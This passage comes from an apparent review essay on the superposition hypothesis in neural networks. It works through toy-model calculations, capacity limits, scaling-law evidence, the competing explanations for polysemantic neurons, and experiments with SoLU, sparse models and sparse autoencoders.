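
which is the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance Iᵢ and added up over features and inputs.

The network can respond to the shortage of dimensions by giving m features an orthogonal direction each and dropping the rest, or by letting directions overlap. Without the ReLU it should always drop them. Adapting a result by Andrew Saxe and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues showed that the loss of the linear network then behaves like

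Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of a direction and Wⱼ·Wᵢ is the overlap between two of them. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second grows with every overlap, positive or negative, and for a linear network this cost always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature.

The ReLU changes the second sum. If only feature i is active, at a value of 1, the false signal on feature j is now ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ). A negative overlap produces no false signal, because the ReLU sets it to zero. A small positive overlap also produces none if the bias is negative enough to cancel it.

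### Five features in two dimensions

In a simple example, five features lie in a plane, with their directions 72 degrees apart and pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Each direction has the same squared length a, and each feature has the same bias b. The overlap is a × cos 72° = 0.309a between neighbours and a × cos 144° = −0.809a between features that are not neighbours.

Suppose feature 1 is active at a value of 1. Recovering it exactly requires a + b = 1. Its neighbours' outputs stay at zero if 0.309a + b is no more than zero, and setting this to exactly zero gives a = 1.447 and b = −0.447. The other two features receive −1.171 − 0.447 = −1.618, so their outputs are also zero. Two dimensions can therefore represent any one of five features without error.

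Trouble starts when two features are active together:

| Active at 1 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active together, each makes the other's output too large. When features 1 and 3 are active together, each pushes the other below zero, since 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, and both are output as zero. Feature 2, which lies between them and is not active, gets 0.447 from each and loses 0.447 to the bias, so it appears at 0.447. Anyone reading the output would wrongly conclude that the input contained only a weak feature 2.

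The harm from interference depends on how often features are active together. If each of the five features is active on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, about 77 percent of inputs have no active feature, 20 percent have exactly one, and 2 percent have more. The pentagon represents inputs with one active feature perfectly, and its average squared error across all inputs is about 0.03. A network that gave two features a dimension each and used the best constant estimate for the other three would average about 0.14. If each feature is active half the time, the pentagon averages about 1.5 and the other network 0.75.

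These figures assume that an active feature always has the value 1. At a value of 0.5 the pentagon would return 0.276, and below 0.309 it would return 0, so a network trained on values between 0 and 1 has to compromise. The trained networks still formed regular pentagons when five equally important features were each active 5 percent of the time. Their feature vectors were slightly longer than 1 and their biases were slightly negative, as in the calculation.

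### What happens as features become rarer

With 20 features of declining importance and five dimensions, the linear network learned the five most important features and ignored the others. The ReLU network did the same when the features were always active. As Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, the network began to store extra ones. Superposition affected the less important features first and, at high sparsity, all of them. The network stored the first extra features in pairs, with one feature's direction exactly the negative of the other's.

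In the simplest test, two features shared one dimension while the researchers varied the sparsity of both and the importance of the second. The network either ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored the two in opposite directions, and it appeared to switch abruptly between these options. The theoretical version compared only these three options. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without a bias exactly and found a fourth, in which both features get similar weights and the network confuses them. He also found that some transitions were smooth. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, reported that the boundaries look quite different with other nonlinearities.

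In a larger model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed separate small shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues thought this looked "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was partly peculiar to their toy model. Their results on features that tend to occur together seem more likely to carry over. Such features had orthogonal directions where possible. Features that never occur together had opposite directions, which makes sense because they can't interfere with each other's readings.

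### Calculating with overlapping features

Elhage and colleagues also tested whether a network can compute with features while they overlap, rather than only store them and read them back. They let the features take values between −1 and 1 and trained a network to output their absolute values, through a hidden layer with its own ReLU. One feature needs two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so a layer of 40 neurons can handle 20 features this way. They trained a layer of that size on 100 features.

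Each neuron responded to a single feature when features were always active, and also when they were active 30 percent of the time. At 10 percent, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 0.1 percent, all of them were highly polysemantic, yet the network still computed useful approximations. In between, the same layer contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons, as layers in InceptionV1 do. Many of the polysemantic neurons responded strongly to one feature and weakly to several others, so someone who looked only at the inputs that activated them most would have mistaken them for single-feature neurons.

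One method the network learned was to share a neuron unequally between two features. Feature A enters with weight 2 and leaves with weight ½, while B enters with −½ and leaves with 2. If B is active at −1, the neuron's output is ½, which correctly adds 1 to B's result and wrongly adds only ¼ to A's. If A is active at 1, the neuron's output is 2, which correctly adds 1 to A's result but wrongly adds 4 to B's. A second neuron strongly suppresses B's result whenever A is positive, pushing it below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

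The absolute value result shows that networks can compute in superposition, at least for one function that treats each feature separately. Elhage and colleagues left open which other computations would work and whether the absolute value function is typical.

### How many features fit

The number of almost orthogonal directions in a layer grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, m, but the number of features the layer can hold grows that fast only if the number of *active* features stays fixed. To recover a list of n numbers of which at most k are nonzero, compressed sensing needs m to be at least proportional to k log(n/k). Here n is the number of features and k is the most that can be active at once. If k stays the same, n can grow exponentially with m.

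In the toy model, each feature has a fixed probability S of being inactive, so the number of active features, k, is roughly (1 − S)n, where n is the total number of features. The number of dimensions, m, must then be at least proportional to −n(1 − S) log(1 − S), so the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Leaving out an unknown constant, this allows about 22 features per dimension if each is active 1 percent of the time and about 145 if each is active 0.1 percent of the time. These are upper limits, because a network layer is a weaker decoder than the algorithms the theory allows.

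Trained networks seem to follow the same formula. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, gave the toy model 10,000 features, equally important and equally frequent, with 50 active on average. In narrow layers the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished them. As the layer widened, more features joined the first group, until at a critical width it included every feature. In both theory and experiments, this width was roughly E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. That is about 265 here, times a constant of order one. The network stored more features than it had dimensions on both sides of the transition, so below the critical width it used superposition and still dropped some features.

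Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, tried to measure how much room real language models have for features. Guha compared the embeddings of different tokens (the words and word pieces a model reads) in dozens of open models, and took two standard deviations above the average similarity as the overlap that a model tolerates. This tolerance was below 0.1 in one group of models and above 0.2 in another, where the embeddings were too similar on average to count as nearly orthogonal. The estimated number of available directions depends exponentially on the tolerance, so a small error in the tolerance changes the estimate enormously. Guha also has to assume that features tolerate as much overlap as embeddings do. Even if they do, the result is an upper limit on how many features could fit, and a model may use far fewer.

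### What it predicts and what it rules out

When Elhage and colleagues compared their toy models with real networks, they relied on facts about polysemantic neurons that researchers already knew. For example, InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are probably rarer. Such matches are reassuring, but by Lakatos's standard they are not new facts. Other consequences of the hypothesis are more useful as tests:

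- Features that rarely occur together should share dimensions, and features that often occur together should be closer to orthogonal.
- Networks with more superposition should be easier to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. An attacker can nudge many features that each overlap a little with the target.
- Training a network to resist such attacks should reduce superposition, and should cost some performance because the network then represents fewer features.
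- Mixture-of-experts models, which switch on only some blocks of neurons for each input, should have less superposition, because they can afford more neurons for the same amount of computation.
- If overlap is the main source of error, the error should fall in a predictable way as a layer gets wider.

The prediction about attacks held in the toy models. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but removing it entirely required training on attacks as large as 80 percent of the size of the input. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) extends these experiments to 100 features in 20 dimensions, and argues that superposition and robustness control each other in such models. Adversarial examples were well known long before 2022, though, and have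 good explanations that don't involve superposition.

The hypothesis also predicts that a layer will not be in superposition if its features pass only through linear operations or if they are active on most inputs. It predicts that no layer will hold more features than the compressed-sensing limit allows, or be able to read out large numbers of them accurately at the same time.

Anyone can check these prohibitions in a toy model, but checking them in a trained language model is much harder because nobody has a list of its true features. Without knowing how many features there are or how sparse they are, researchers can adjust the hypothesis as easily as astronomers could adjust the Vulcan hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues listed a statistical test for superposition and a way to estimate the sparsity of real features among their open questions.

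### Width and the scaling laws

The superposition hypothesis's most precise prediction is about width. As language models get bigger, their loss, which measures how badly they predict the next token, falls as a power of their size. Theorists disagree about what causes these regularities, which are called scaling laws. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a version of the toy model in which some features are more frequent than others. They varied the amount of superposition by adjusting the training rule, without changing the data.

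With little superposition, the network learned the most common features, and the loss came from the features it ignored. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the network's width, so the rate depends heavily on the data. With strong superposition, the loss came from overlaps between feature directions. When many more than m directions share m dimensions as evenly as possible, the typical overlap is about 1/√m. The error depends on the square of the overlap, so the loss should fall as 1/m, halving when the width doubles. In the toy model, this held for a wide range of feature frequencies and failed only when they were very uneven.

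Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on DeepMind's Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Under weak superposition, the loss would instead have fallen very slowly with width, because token frequencies in text have an α close to 1.

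Liu and colleagues' prediction that loss falls as 1/width is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. They treated tokens as the features, and a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens can't fit into a few thousand dimensions without overlap. Finding superposition there was therefore almost guaranteed, and it is little evidence about features in the middle of the network. Even random directions in m dimensions would have squared overlaps of about 1/m. The prediction also covers only the error from representing features. To extend it to the whole loss, Liu and colleagues had to assume that the error from processing features through the layers falls at a similar rate. In an earlier toy model, loss also falls as 1/width, but for the unrelated reason that many neurons doing the same noisy job average out their errors. Liu and colleagues think this explanation applies mainly to networks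 with more parameters than they need.

Guo and colleagues later made the prediction more specific by finding that the loss falls roughly as 1/m only above the critical width and depends only weakly on width below it. If real models showed this change in slope at the width the formula gives, it would be harder to explain in other ways than a slope near 1. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) studies the course of training instead of network width, and finds that without superposition the rate of learning depends on the statistics of the data.

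In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) started from the same theory and asked how to divide a fixed number of parameters between depth and width. They trained small language models in 152 shapes and measured how strongly and how similarly the output responds to different parts of the input. Among models of equal size, a lower value usually went with lower loss. The correlation was at least 0.95 for sizes from 10 million parameters up, but slightly negative at 1 and 1.6 million. The measure doesn't count features, so even the strong correlations support superposition only indirectly.

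### What features put in by hand can establish

The basic results of the toy model are solid. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, reproduced many of them with their own code. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders as having grown out of a hypothesis that was "empirically verified in a toy setting". This is fair as long as "verified" means that superposition can happen and that ordinary training can produce it, both of which could reasonably be doubted before 2022.

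Elhage and colleagues chose the features in their toy model. They made them sparse and independent, supplied more of them than the layer had dimensions, and trained the network to reproduce all of them. No toy model can show whether a language model's inputs break down into features like these. The equation h = Wx also gives each feature a direction (or none) before training starts, so the experiment could not test the claim that features are directions. It did test superposition, because the network could drop the extra features, and it did so when features were active all the time.

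## Whether superposition is what makes neurons polysemantic

Training can produce superposition in a toy model, but that doesn't explain why neuron 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars. Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons and propose superposition as one cause. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one feature. But neurons can also respond to several features, or seem to, when the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Scherlis and colleagues noted in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) that polysemanticity has other causes. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) described superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons.

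### Neurons that only look polysemantic

A neuron that appears to have several meanings may have only one that nobody has noticed. In ResNet50, an image classifier, neuron 1506 responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Dreyer and colleagues found it in 2024, and *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites it as a typical polysemantic neuron. Clock faces and combination locks are both dials with marks around the edge, and the birds may resemble them in some way that is hard to see. If the neuron responds to one property that all three share, an artificial image with only that property should activate it, and editing the property out of a photograph should stop the response. If the neuron combines separate features, no single property will explain its response to all three.

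In language models, the shared property may be a word. A neuron that fires for both "river bank" and "savings bank" may be detecting the word "bank" rather than combining two unrelated concepts. In that case it should not fire for "riverside" or "lender". In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) took 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses and compared neuron activations across pairs of sentences that shared the word, the meaning, both or neither. In all nine models they tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations overlapped more when the sentences shared only the word than when they shared only the meaning. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning.

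A standard score flags some neurons as polysemantic, and about 57 percent of the pairs of inputs that activated those neurons shared a word. Every test input contained an ambiguous word, though, so this figure doesn't apply to ordinary text. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the score for word identity in GPT-2, only 6.5 percent of the flagged neurons in one layer lost the label, and 10.4 percent on average across layers. They consider this estimate conservative because they corrected for only the 50 clearest word detectors per word. Word identity does distort the measurements, but on these numbers it doesn't explain most polysemantic neurons.

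A neuron could also track a real property that people have no concept for. Wet-bulb temperature, which indicates how well sweating can cool the body, rises with both heat and humidity. To someone who had never heard of it, a neuron that tracked it would seem to mix heat and humidity. If the neuron tracks a single property like this, one formula should predict all of its outputs, including the weak ones, and later layers should use the output without separating heat from humidity. If heat and humidity were instead two features in superposition, later layers should be able to separate them.

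### Several meanings with neurons to spare

In other explanations, the neuron does have several meanings, but the layer isn't short of space. The simplest is rotation, where the feature directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons, as with curves and fur in the two-neuron layer. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number* treats polysemanticity in general this way, as a consequence of the same point having different coordinates on different axes. Bereska and Gavves (2024) also point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that neurons can be polysemantic when a layer has exactly as many neurons as features.

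Neurons could be polysemantic without superposition if a layer's features were rotated relative to its neurons. The usual objection is that an activation function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so training tends to align features with neurons. That tendency may be weak, and it is absent in the parts of a language model that have no such function. If rotation were the only cause, researchers could separate all of a layer's features by choosing new axes, with no more axes than neurons. They can't do this under superposition, because the layer has more features than neurons.

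The layer may also use a code in which features aren't directions. Suppose that a neuron's output is about 1 for cats and about 3 for cars. Tripling the output for a photograph of a cat would then make later layers treat it as a car, whereas on the direction claim they should treat it as more strongly a cat. Or the neuron may hold an intermediate step of a calculation. A network can multiply two numbers using the identity

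xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

with some neurons responding to the sum and others to the difference. A neuron of the first kind fires when either x or y is large, so it looks polysemantic, but the layer is handling only two quantities. If this is what is going on, each mixture should correspond to something that the calculation needs. Cats and cars are hard to explain this way.

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, proposed that some neurons are polysemantic by accident. Training starts from random weights, so each feature is slightly correlated with some neurons by chance. If training also favours sparse activations, the neuron most correlated with a feature at the start usually becomes the only one to represent it. But the same neuron may be the most correlated with two unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes, and end up representing both.

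With n features and m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting out with the same neuron. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so on average n(n − 1)/(2m) pairs start out sharing a neuron. For 100 features and 200 neurons, that is about 25 pairs, even though the layer has twice as many neurons as features.

*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report by Lecomte and colleagues, describes what happens next in a small network much like the toy model, with a penalty on activations and only one feature active at a time. If the two features have weights of the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the final ReLU removes the false signal, and training does not separate the features. About half of all collisions involve opposite signs, which gives roughly n²/4m polysemantic neurons, or 12 in the example. The counts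 in trained networks matched this formula fairly well.

Superposition is unnecessary in a layer with one neuron per feature, but under this explanation, accidental sharing becomes rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, or about 10,000 neurons for 100 features. Lecomte and colleagues also suggested a way to separate features that share a neuron by accident: duplicate the neuron, halve the outgoing weights, add a little noise to the incoming weights and continue training, after which each copy might come to represent one feature. They left open whether most polysemanticity in real networks is accidental.

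A commenter on the report objected that the two features never occur together in this network, and predicted that most or all of the polysemantic neurons would disappear if the features sometimes did. The reply was that most pairs of unrelated features very rarely occur together, though it would be good to measure the effect. The reply seems reasonable, but the network that demonstrates accidental sharing is at least as artificial as the one that demonstrates superposition.

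The accidental case also exposes a problem with the definition of superposition. Two features that share a neuron with opposite signs have opposite directions, so WᵀW has no inverse and the algebraic test would count the layer as being in superposition. By the usual definition it isn't, because the layer has more dimensions than features. The two directions are the same whether the features share a neuron by chance or because the layer has too few dimensions, so an analyst who looks only at those directions can't tell which is the reason.

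### SoLU: cleaner neurons, and what they cost

The first serious attempt to remove superposition from language models came in June 2022, a few months before the toy model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with one designed to line features up with neurons:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns the list of numbers x into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by its share. This leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Vector length doesn't fully explain the difference, because (2, 0, 0, 0) is as long as (1, 1, 1, 1) but keeps about 70 percent of its length, compared with 25 percent. SoLU therefore shrinks a feature much more when it is spread over many neurons than when it is on one.

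Some of the researchers then judged 60 random neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two reading passages that strongly activated each neuron, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. At sizes from 1 to 40 layers, about 35 percent of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60 percent in the SoLU models. At the largest size, with 64 layers and around 50 billion parameters, the shares were 33 and 42 percent, a difference of about five neurons.

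Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues wrote that this was "exactly what we'd expect to see if the superposition hypothesis was true". They then added a LayerNorm, which rescales each activation vector to a standard size, after the SoLU. With this change, the models performed like ordinary models within about 5 percent of their size, and their neurons stayed easier to interpret when viewed before the LayerNorm.

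"Softmax Linear Units" attributes the recovery in performance to the LayerNorm letting superposition back in. SoLU shrinks a vector that is spread over many neurons, and the LayerNorm enlarges it again, so spread-out features can still reach the rest of the network. The paper treats the recovery as "the first real (albeit circumstantial) evidence" for superposition over the alternatives.

The researchers counted both the loss of performance and its recovery as support for the superposition hypothesis, and it's hard to find a result of this experiment that would have counted against it. The obvious candidate is cleaner neurons with no loss of performance, because a network that relies on sharing neurons should do worse when it can't share them. SoLU with a LayerNorm appeared to produce that result, but they concluded that superposition was still present in the small activations. If the neurons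 had not become cleaner, the researchers could have said that SoLU was too weak to prevent superposition.

The researchers did test the idea of hidden features. If the LayerNorm amplifies features that SoLU had suppressed, weak activations after the LayerNorm should often be unrelated to the neuron's apparent meaning. One researcher took a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right" and sorted about a thousand examples from before and after the LayerNorm. Unrelated examples were much more common afterwards, mostly among the weak activations. This confirmed the kind of additional prediction that Lakatos asked for. But the detailed count covered a single neuron, and the person sorting the examples knew what to expect.

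Another, more mundane explanation is that SoLU caused problems with the scale of activations and with optimization, as the researchers suspected when they first added the LayerNorm. If so, performance would have dropped without the LayerNorm and recovered with it whether or not the models used superposition. At most, the drop is evidence against the idea that features are merely rotated relative to the neurons, since training could have aligned such features with the neurons with little loss in performance.

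Part of the increase from 35 to 60 percent did not require SoLU, since a 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model. In a note added later, the researchers said they had become more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron with one meaning when it fires strongly may have others when it fires weakly. This matters most for methods like SoLU, which select for clean strong activations.

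### One active neuron at a time

A more direct test is to make superposition impossible and see whether the neurons become monosemantic. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Towards Monosemanticity* by training models with increasingly sparse activations, in the extreme case allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. Such a layer has no superposition, because it cannot encode a feature as a pattern across several neurons, but its neurons were still polysemantic. The researchers, many of whom had worked on SoLU, had expected the neurons to become monosemantic, though perhaps with a large loss of performance.

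Bricken and colleagues explained this with a model whose one neuron either fires or doesn't. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each is always followed by its own next token. The loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over cases.

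If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty in a quarter of cases, for a loss of zero. In the other three quarters it has to guess among three tokens, for a loss of ln 3. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2. The last column of the table works out the same cases for squared error:

| Neuron fires for | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
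|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.50 |

The neuron with two meanings has the lower loss because it carries more information. A neuron that fires half the time carries as much information as an on-off signal can. A neuron that fires for one rare feature almost never fires and carries very little, so it would carry more if it also fired for other features. This advantage depends on how often each feature occurs. If A made up half of the cases and the other three a sixth each, firing for A alone would give a lower loss (0.55) than firing for A and B together (0.61).

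In this example, the two kinds of neuron give the same squared error. The toy model used squared error, so it was poorly suited to revealing this cause of polysemantic neurons. Language models train on cross-entropy, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that these models will generally have polysemantic neurons even where superposition is impossible.

This result refutes the claim that superposition is *necessary* for polysemantic neurons, but not the looser idea that neurons are polysemantic because there are too few of them. With four neurons, each feature could have its own and the loss would be zero. But under the superposition hypothesis, later layers can still tell the features apart, as they are supposed to with the cars and dogs in InceptionV1. Here the layer has lost the difference between A and B, and later layers can't recover it.

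It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary networks. The argument is strongest for a layer in which only one neuron can fire, and such layers are very unusual. When hundreds of neurons are active together, a network can carry the same information in many other ways.

In response, Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to design language models without superposition and instead trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary models. This training uses squared error, which avoids this particular problem. They now called superposition "one potential cause" of polysemanticity, but still believed that ordinary layers use it. They deserve credit for publishing a counterexample to their own expectation, and the weaker claim is probably right. It is also harder to test. Before these experiments, removing superposition was expected to produce clean neurons. Afterwards, polysemantic neurons were weaker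 evidence for superposition, and finding them in a layer without superposition no longer counted against the hypothesis.

### Compressing a sparse layer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, in *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026), took a layer whose neurons were already fairly monosemantic and compressed it into a smaller one to see what happened to the neurons. The features came from training on text, unlike those in the toy model.

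They trained five-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. In their main model, the part of each layer that is comparable to the dense models below has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight strongest can be active on any token. To measure how interpretable the neurons were, they had GPT-4o-mini describe what activates each of 100 random neurons, then use the description to predict which new passages would activate the neuron. Guessing would score 0.5.

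| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, eight active at a time | 8,192 | 0.866 |

In the compression test, a dense layer of 1,024 neurons (the student) was trained to produce the same outputs as the sparse model's middle layer (the teacher) from the same inputs. The student did this well, with a normalized error of 0.078, where zero is perfect. Each teacher neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 student neurons, and each student neuron to about 150 teacher neurons. The four strongest influences on student neuron 310 involved body parts after "own", verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

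The student's weights are consistent with this. For each student neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weights of the teacher neurons it corresponded to, counting the stronger ones more heavily. The result had a typical cosine similarity of 0.60 with the student neuron's weights (1 means the same direction and 0 means orthogonal). Shuffling the correspondence reduced this to 0.15.

This is good evidence that compression can turn clean neurons into polysemantic ones while preserving most of what the layer does. The student could have copied the most important teacher neurons and ignored the rest, but its low error suggests that it didn't. The figure of 150 adds little because it roughly follows from the figure of 20. If each of the 8,192 teacher neurons uses 20 of the 1,024 student neurons, each student neuron has to serve 160 teacher neurons on average, whatever the features are.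 The figure of 20 is more informative because it could have been different. It means that each teacher neuron is represented by a fairly small group of student neurons rather than spread evenly over all of them.

Korznikov and colleagues matched teacher neurons to student neurons by averaging the student's activations over the inputs on which a teacher neuron fires. They found that teacher neurons that often fire together corresponded to more similar sets of student neurons than teacher neurons that rarely do. This seems to go against the toy model, in which features that occurred together got orthogonal directions where possible. But the comparison can't settle the matter, because if two teacher neurons fire on the same inputs, their averages will be similar however the student stores them.

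The larger limitation is that the student was trained only to imitate the teacher, not to predict text. The experiment covers one layer of a very small model, and the teacher was sparse by design. It shows what happens when someone compresses a wide, sparse layer. The superposition hypothesis holds that ordinary networks behave as if they were compressed versions of such layers, but the experiment assumes this instead of testing it.

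The scores in the table are some evidence against that assumption. Going from 1,024 to 8,192 neurons raised the dense model's score only from 0.605 to 0.667, and the confidence intervals overlap. In the sparse model, 8,192 neurons were enough for fairly clean features and the same loss as the smaller dense model. If neurons were polysemantic mainly for lack of space, we would expect the wide dense model to have much cleaner neurons than it does. A wider layer may represent more features and so stay just as crowded. The dense models did get better at predicting text as they got wider, which fits this explanation, but checking it would require counting the features. Rotation and accidental sharing would explain the low score without any crowding.

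The sparse model also suggests that Bricken and colleagues were a little too pessimistic about designing networks whose neurons each have a single meaning. The model has 8,192 neurons per layer and only has to predict children's stories, so it may have enough neurons that giving each one several meanings no longer helps.

### Removing connections instead of activations

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections between neurons by forcing most weights to be zero while training language models on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections has little opportunity to help represent features spread across many neurons.

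Gao and colleagues chose 20 simple tasks and, for each one, removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss. To close a string with the right quotation mark, for example, one model used a neuron that detects opening quotation marks and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When they checked the parts of this circuit on all kinds of training text, some were exactly monosemantic and others were not, so even extreme restrictions on weights did not make every neuron monosemantic.

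At a fixed model size, sparser weights gave smaller circuits and worse predictions. The worse predictions resemble the performance loss from SoLU and are just as ambiguous, because removing 999 of every 1,000 connections could harm a network for many reasons. More interestingly, when Gao and colleagues kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and made the model larger, predictions improved and circuits got smaller. We would expect this if more room reduces the need to share neurons. But the larger models also had fewer connections per neuron, which alone could make circuits smaller, and Gao and colleagues measured the size of circuits, not the number of meanings per neuron. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) reproduced their main results and argued that the extracted circuits may not match the models' real computations. The experiment is weak evidence about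 what causes polysemanticity in ordinary models.

### How much superposition explains

Superposition is sufficient to make neurons polysemantic. The toy model showed this for features that researchers put in by hand, and the compression test extended it to features learned from text. Superposition isn't necessary, since the one-neuron-at-a-time models and the accidental collisions produced polysemantic neurons without it. Nobody knows how much of the polysemanticity in an ordinary language model comes from superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues say in their September 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that nobody has measured the relative contributions of superposition and the competing explanations in a trained model. The closest anyone has come to measuring one explanation's share is Ait Hou and Hwa's correction for word identity, which removes 6.5 to 10.4 percent of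 the flagged neurons in GPT-2.

The amount of polysemanticity to explain is also uncertain. Shi and colleagues cite work by Bolukbasi and others, who found that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction show a coherent pattern about as often as those that most strongly activate a neuron. If so, lists of these inputs, which researchers have often used to decide what a neuron means, are poor evidence about how a layer stores its features. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that descriptions of a model's activity in terms of neurons are as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. This suggests that neurons are a better starting point than the long search for alternatives would imply, though it doesn't mean that they are monosemantic.

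Superposition probably causes much of the polysemanticity in language models. There are surely more things worth representing about text than the few thousand neurons in a typical layer, and most of them are absent from most texts. The toy model used superposition under these conditions. This argument rests on plausibility and could have been made before any of the experiments. Better evidence would be finding more separate features that can be read out of a trained layer than the layer has neurons. Neither rotation nor a neuron whose meanings can no longer be told apart could produce such an excess. Counting the features requires a way to find them without knowing in advance what they are.

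## What sparse dictionaries found and what that confirms

If a layer stores its features in superposition and only a few are active at a time, each activation vector should be a sum of a few directions from a long list. A search for that list, allowing more directions than the layer has neurons, should find directions that each respond to one thing. Elhage and colleagues suggested this search in 2022, and by the end of 2023 it had found thousands of such directions in language models. Whether that confirms superposition depends on what the same search would have found if the hypothesis were false.

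### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers call the learned list a dictionary and each item in it a latent. (Many papers call the items features, which assumes the point at issue.) The usual way to learn a dictionary is to train a sparse autoencoder, which has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x and calculates how active each latent is:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − c) + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights for latent i, bᵢ is its bias, and c is a constant vector. Because of the ReLU, a latent can be completely off. The decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the latents' directions dᵢ, each in proportion to its activity:

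x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following as small as possible, on average over many activation vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on total activity, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more latents than dimensions could reconstruct its input perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless. Every direction dᵢ has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could make the penalty tiny by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions to compensate.

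The penalty also makes activations too small. Suppose a latent points exactly along a feature that is active at strength a. Minimizing (a − f)² + λf over the latent's activation f gives f = a − λ/2, so the autoencoder underestimates the feature's strength by λ/2, and it misses the feature altogether if a is smaller than that. Some newer designs instead keep a fixed number of the most active latents and set the rest to zero.

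Bricken and colleagues chose this simple encoder over stronger dictionary-learning methods partly because they worried that these might recover features the network can't access. They also pointed out that the autoencoder is trained only on the activations, not on what the network later does with them. Any sensible effect of a latent on the network's output is therefore independent evidence about that latent.

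### From artificial data to a small language model

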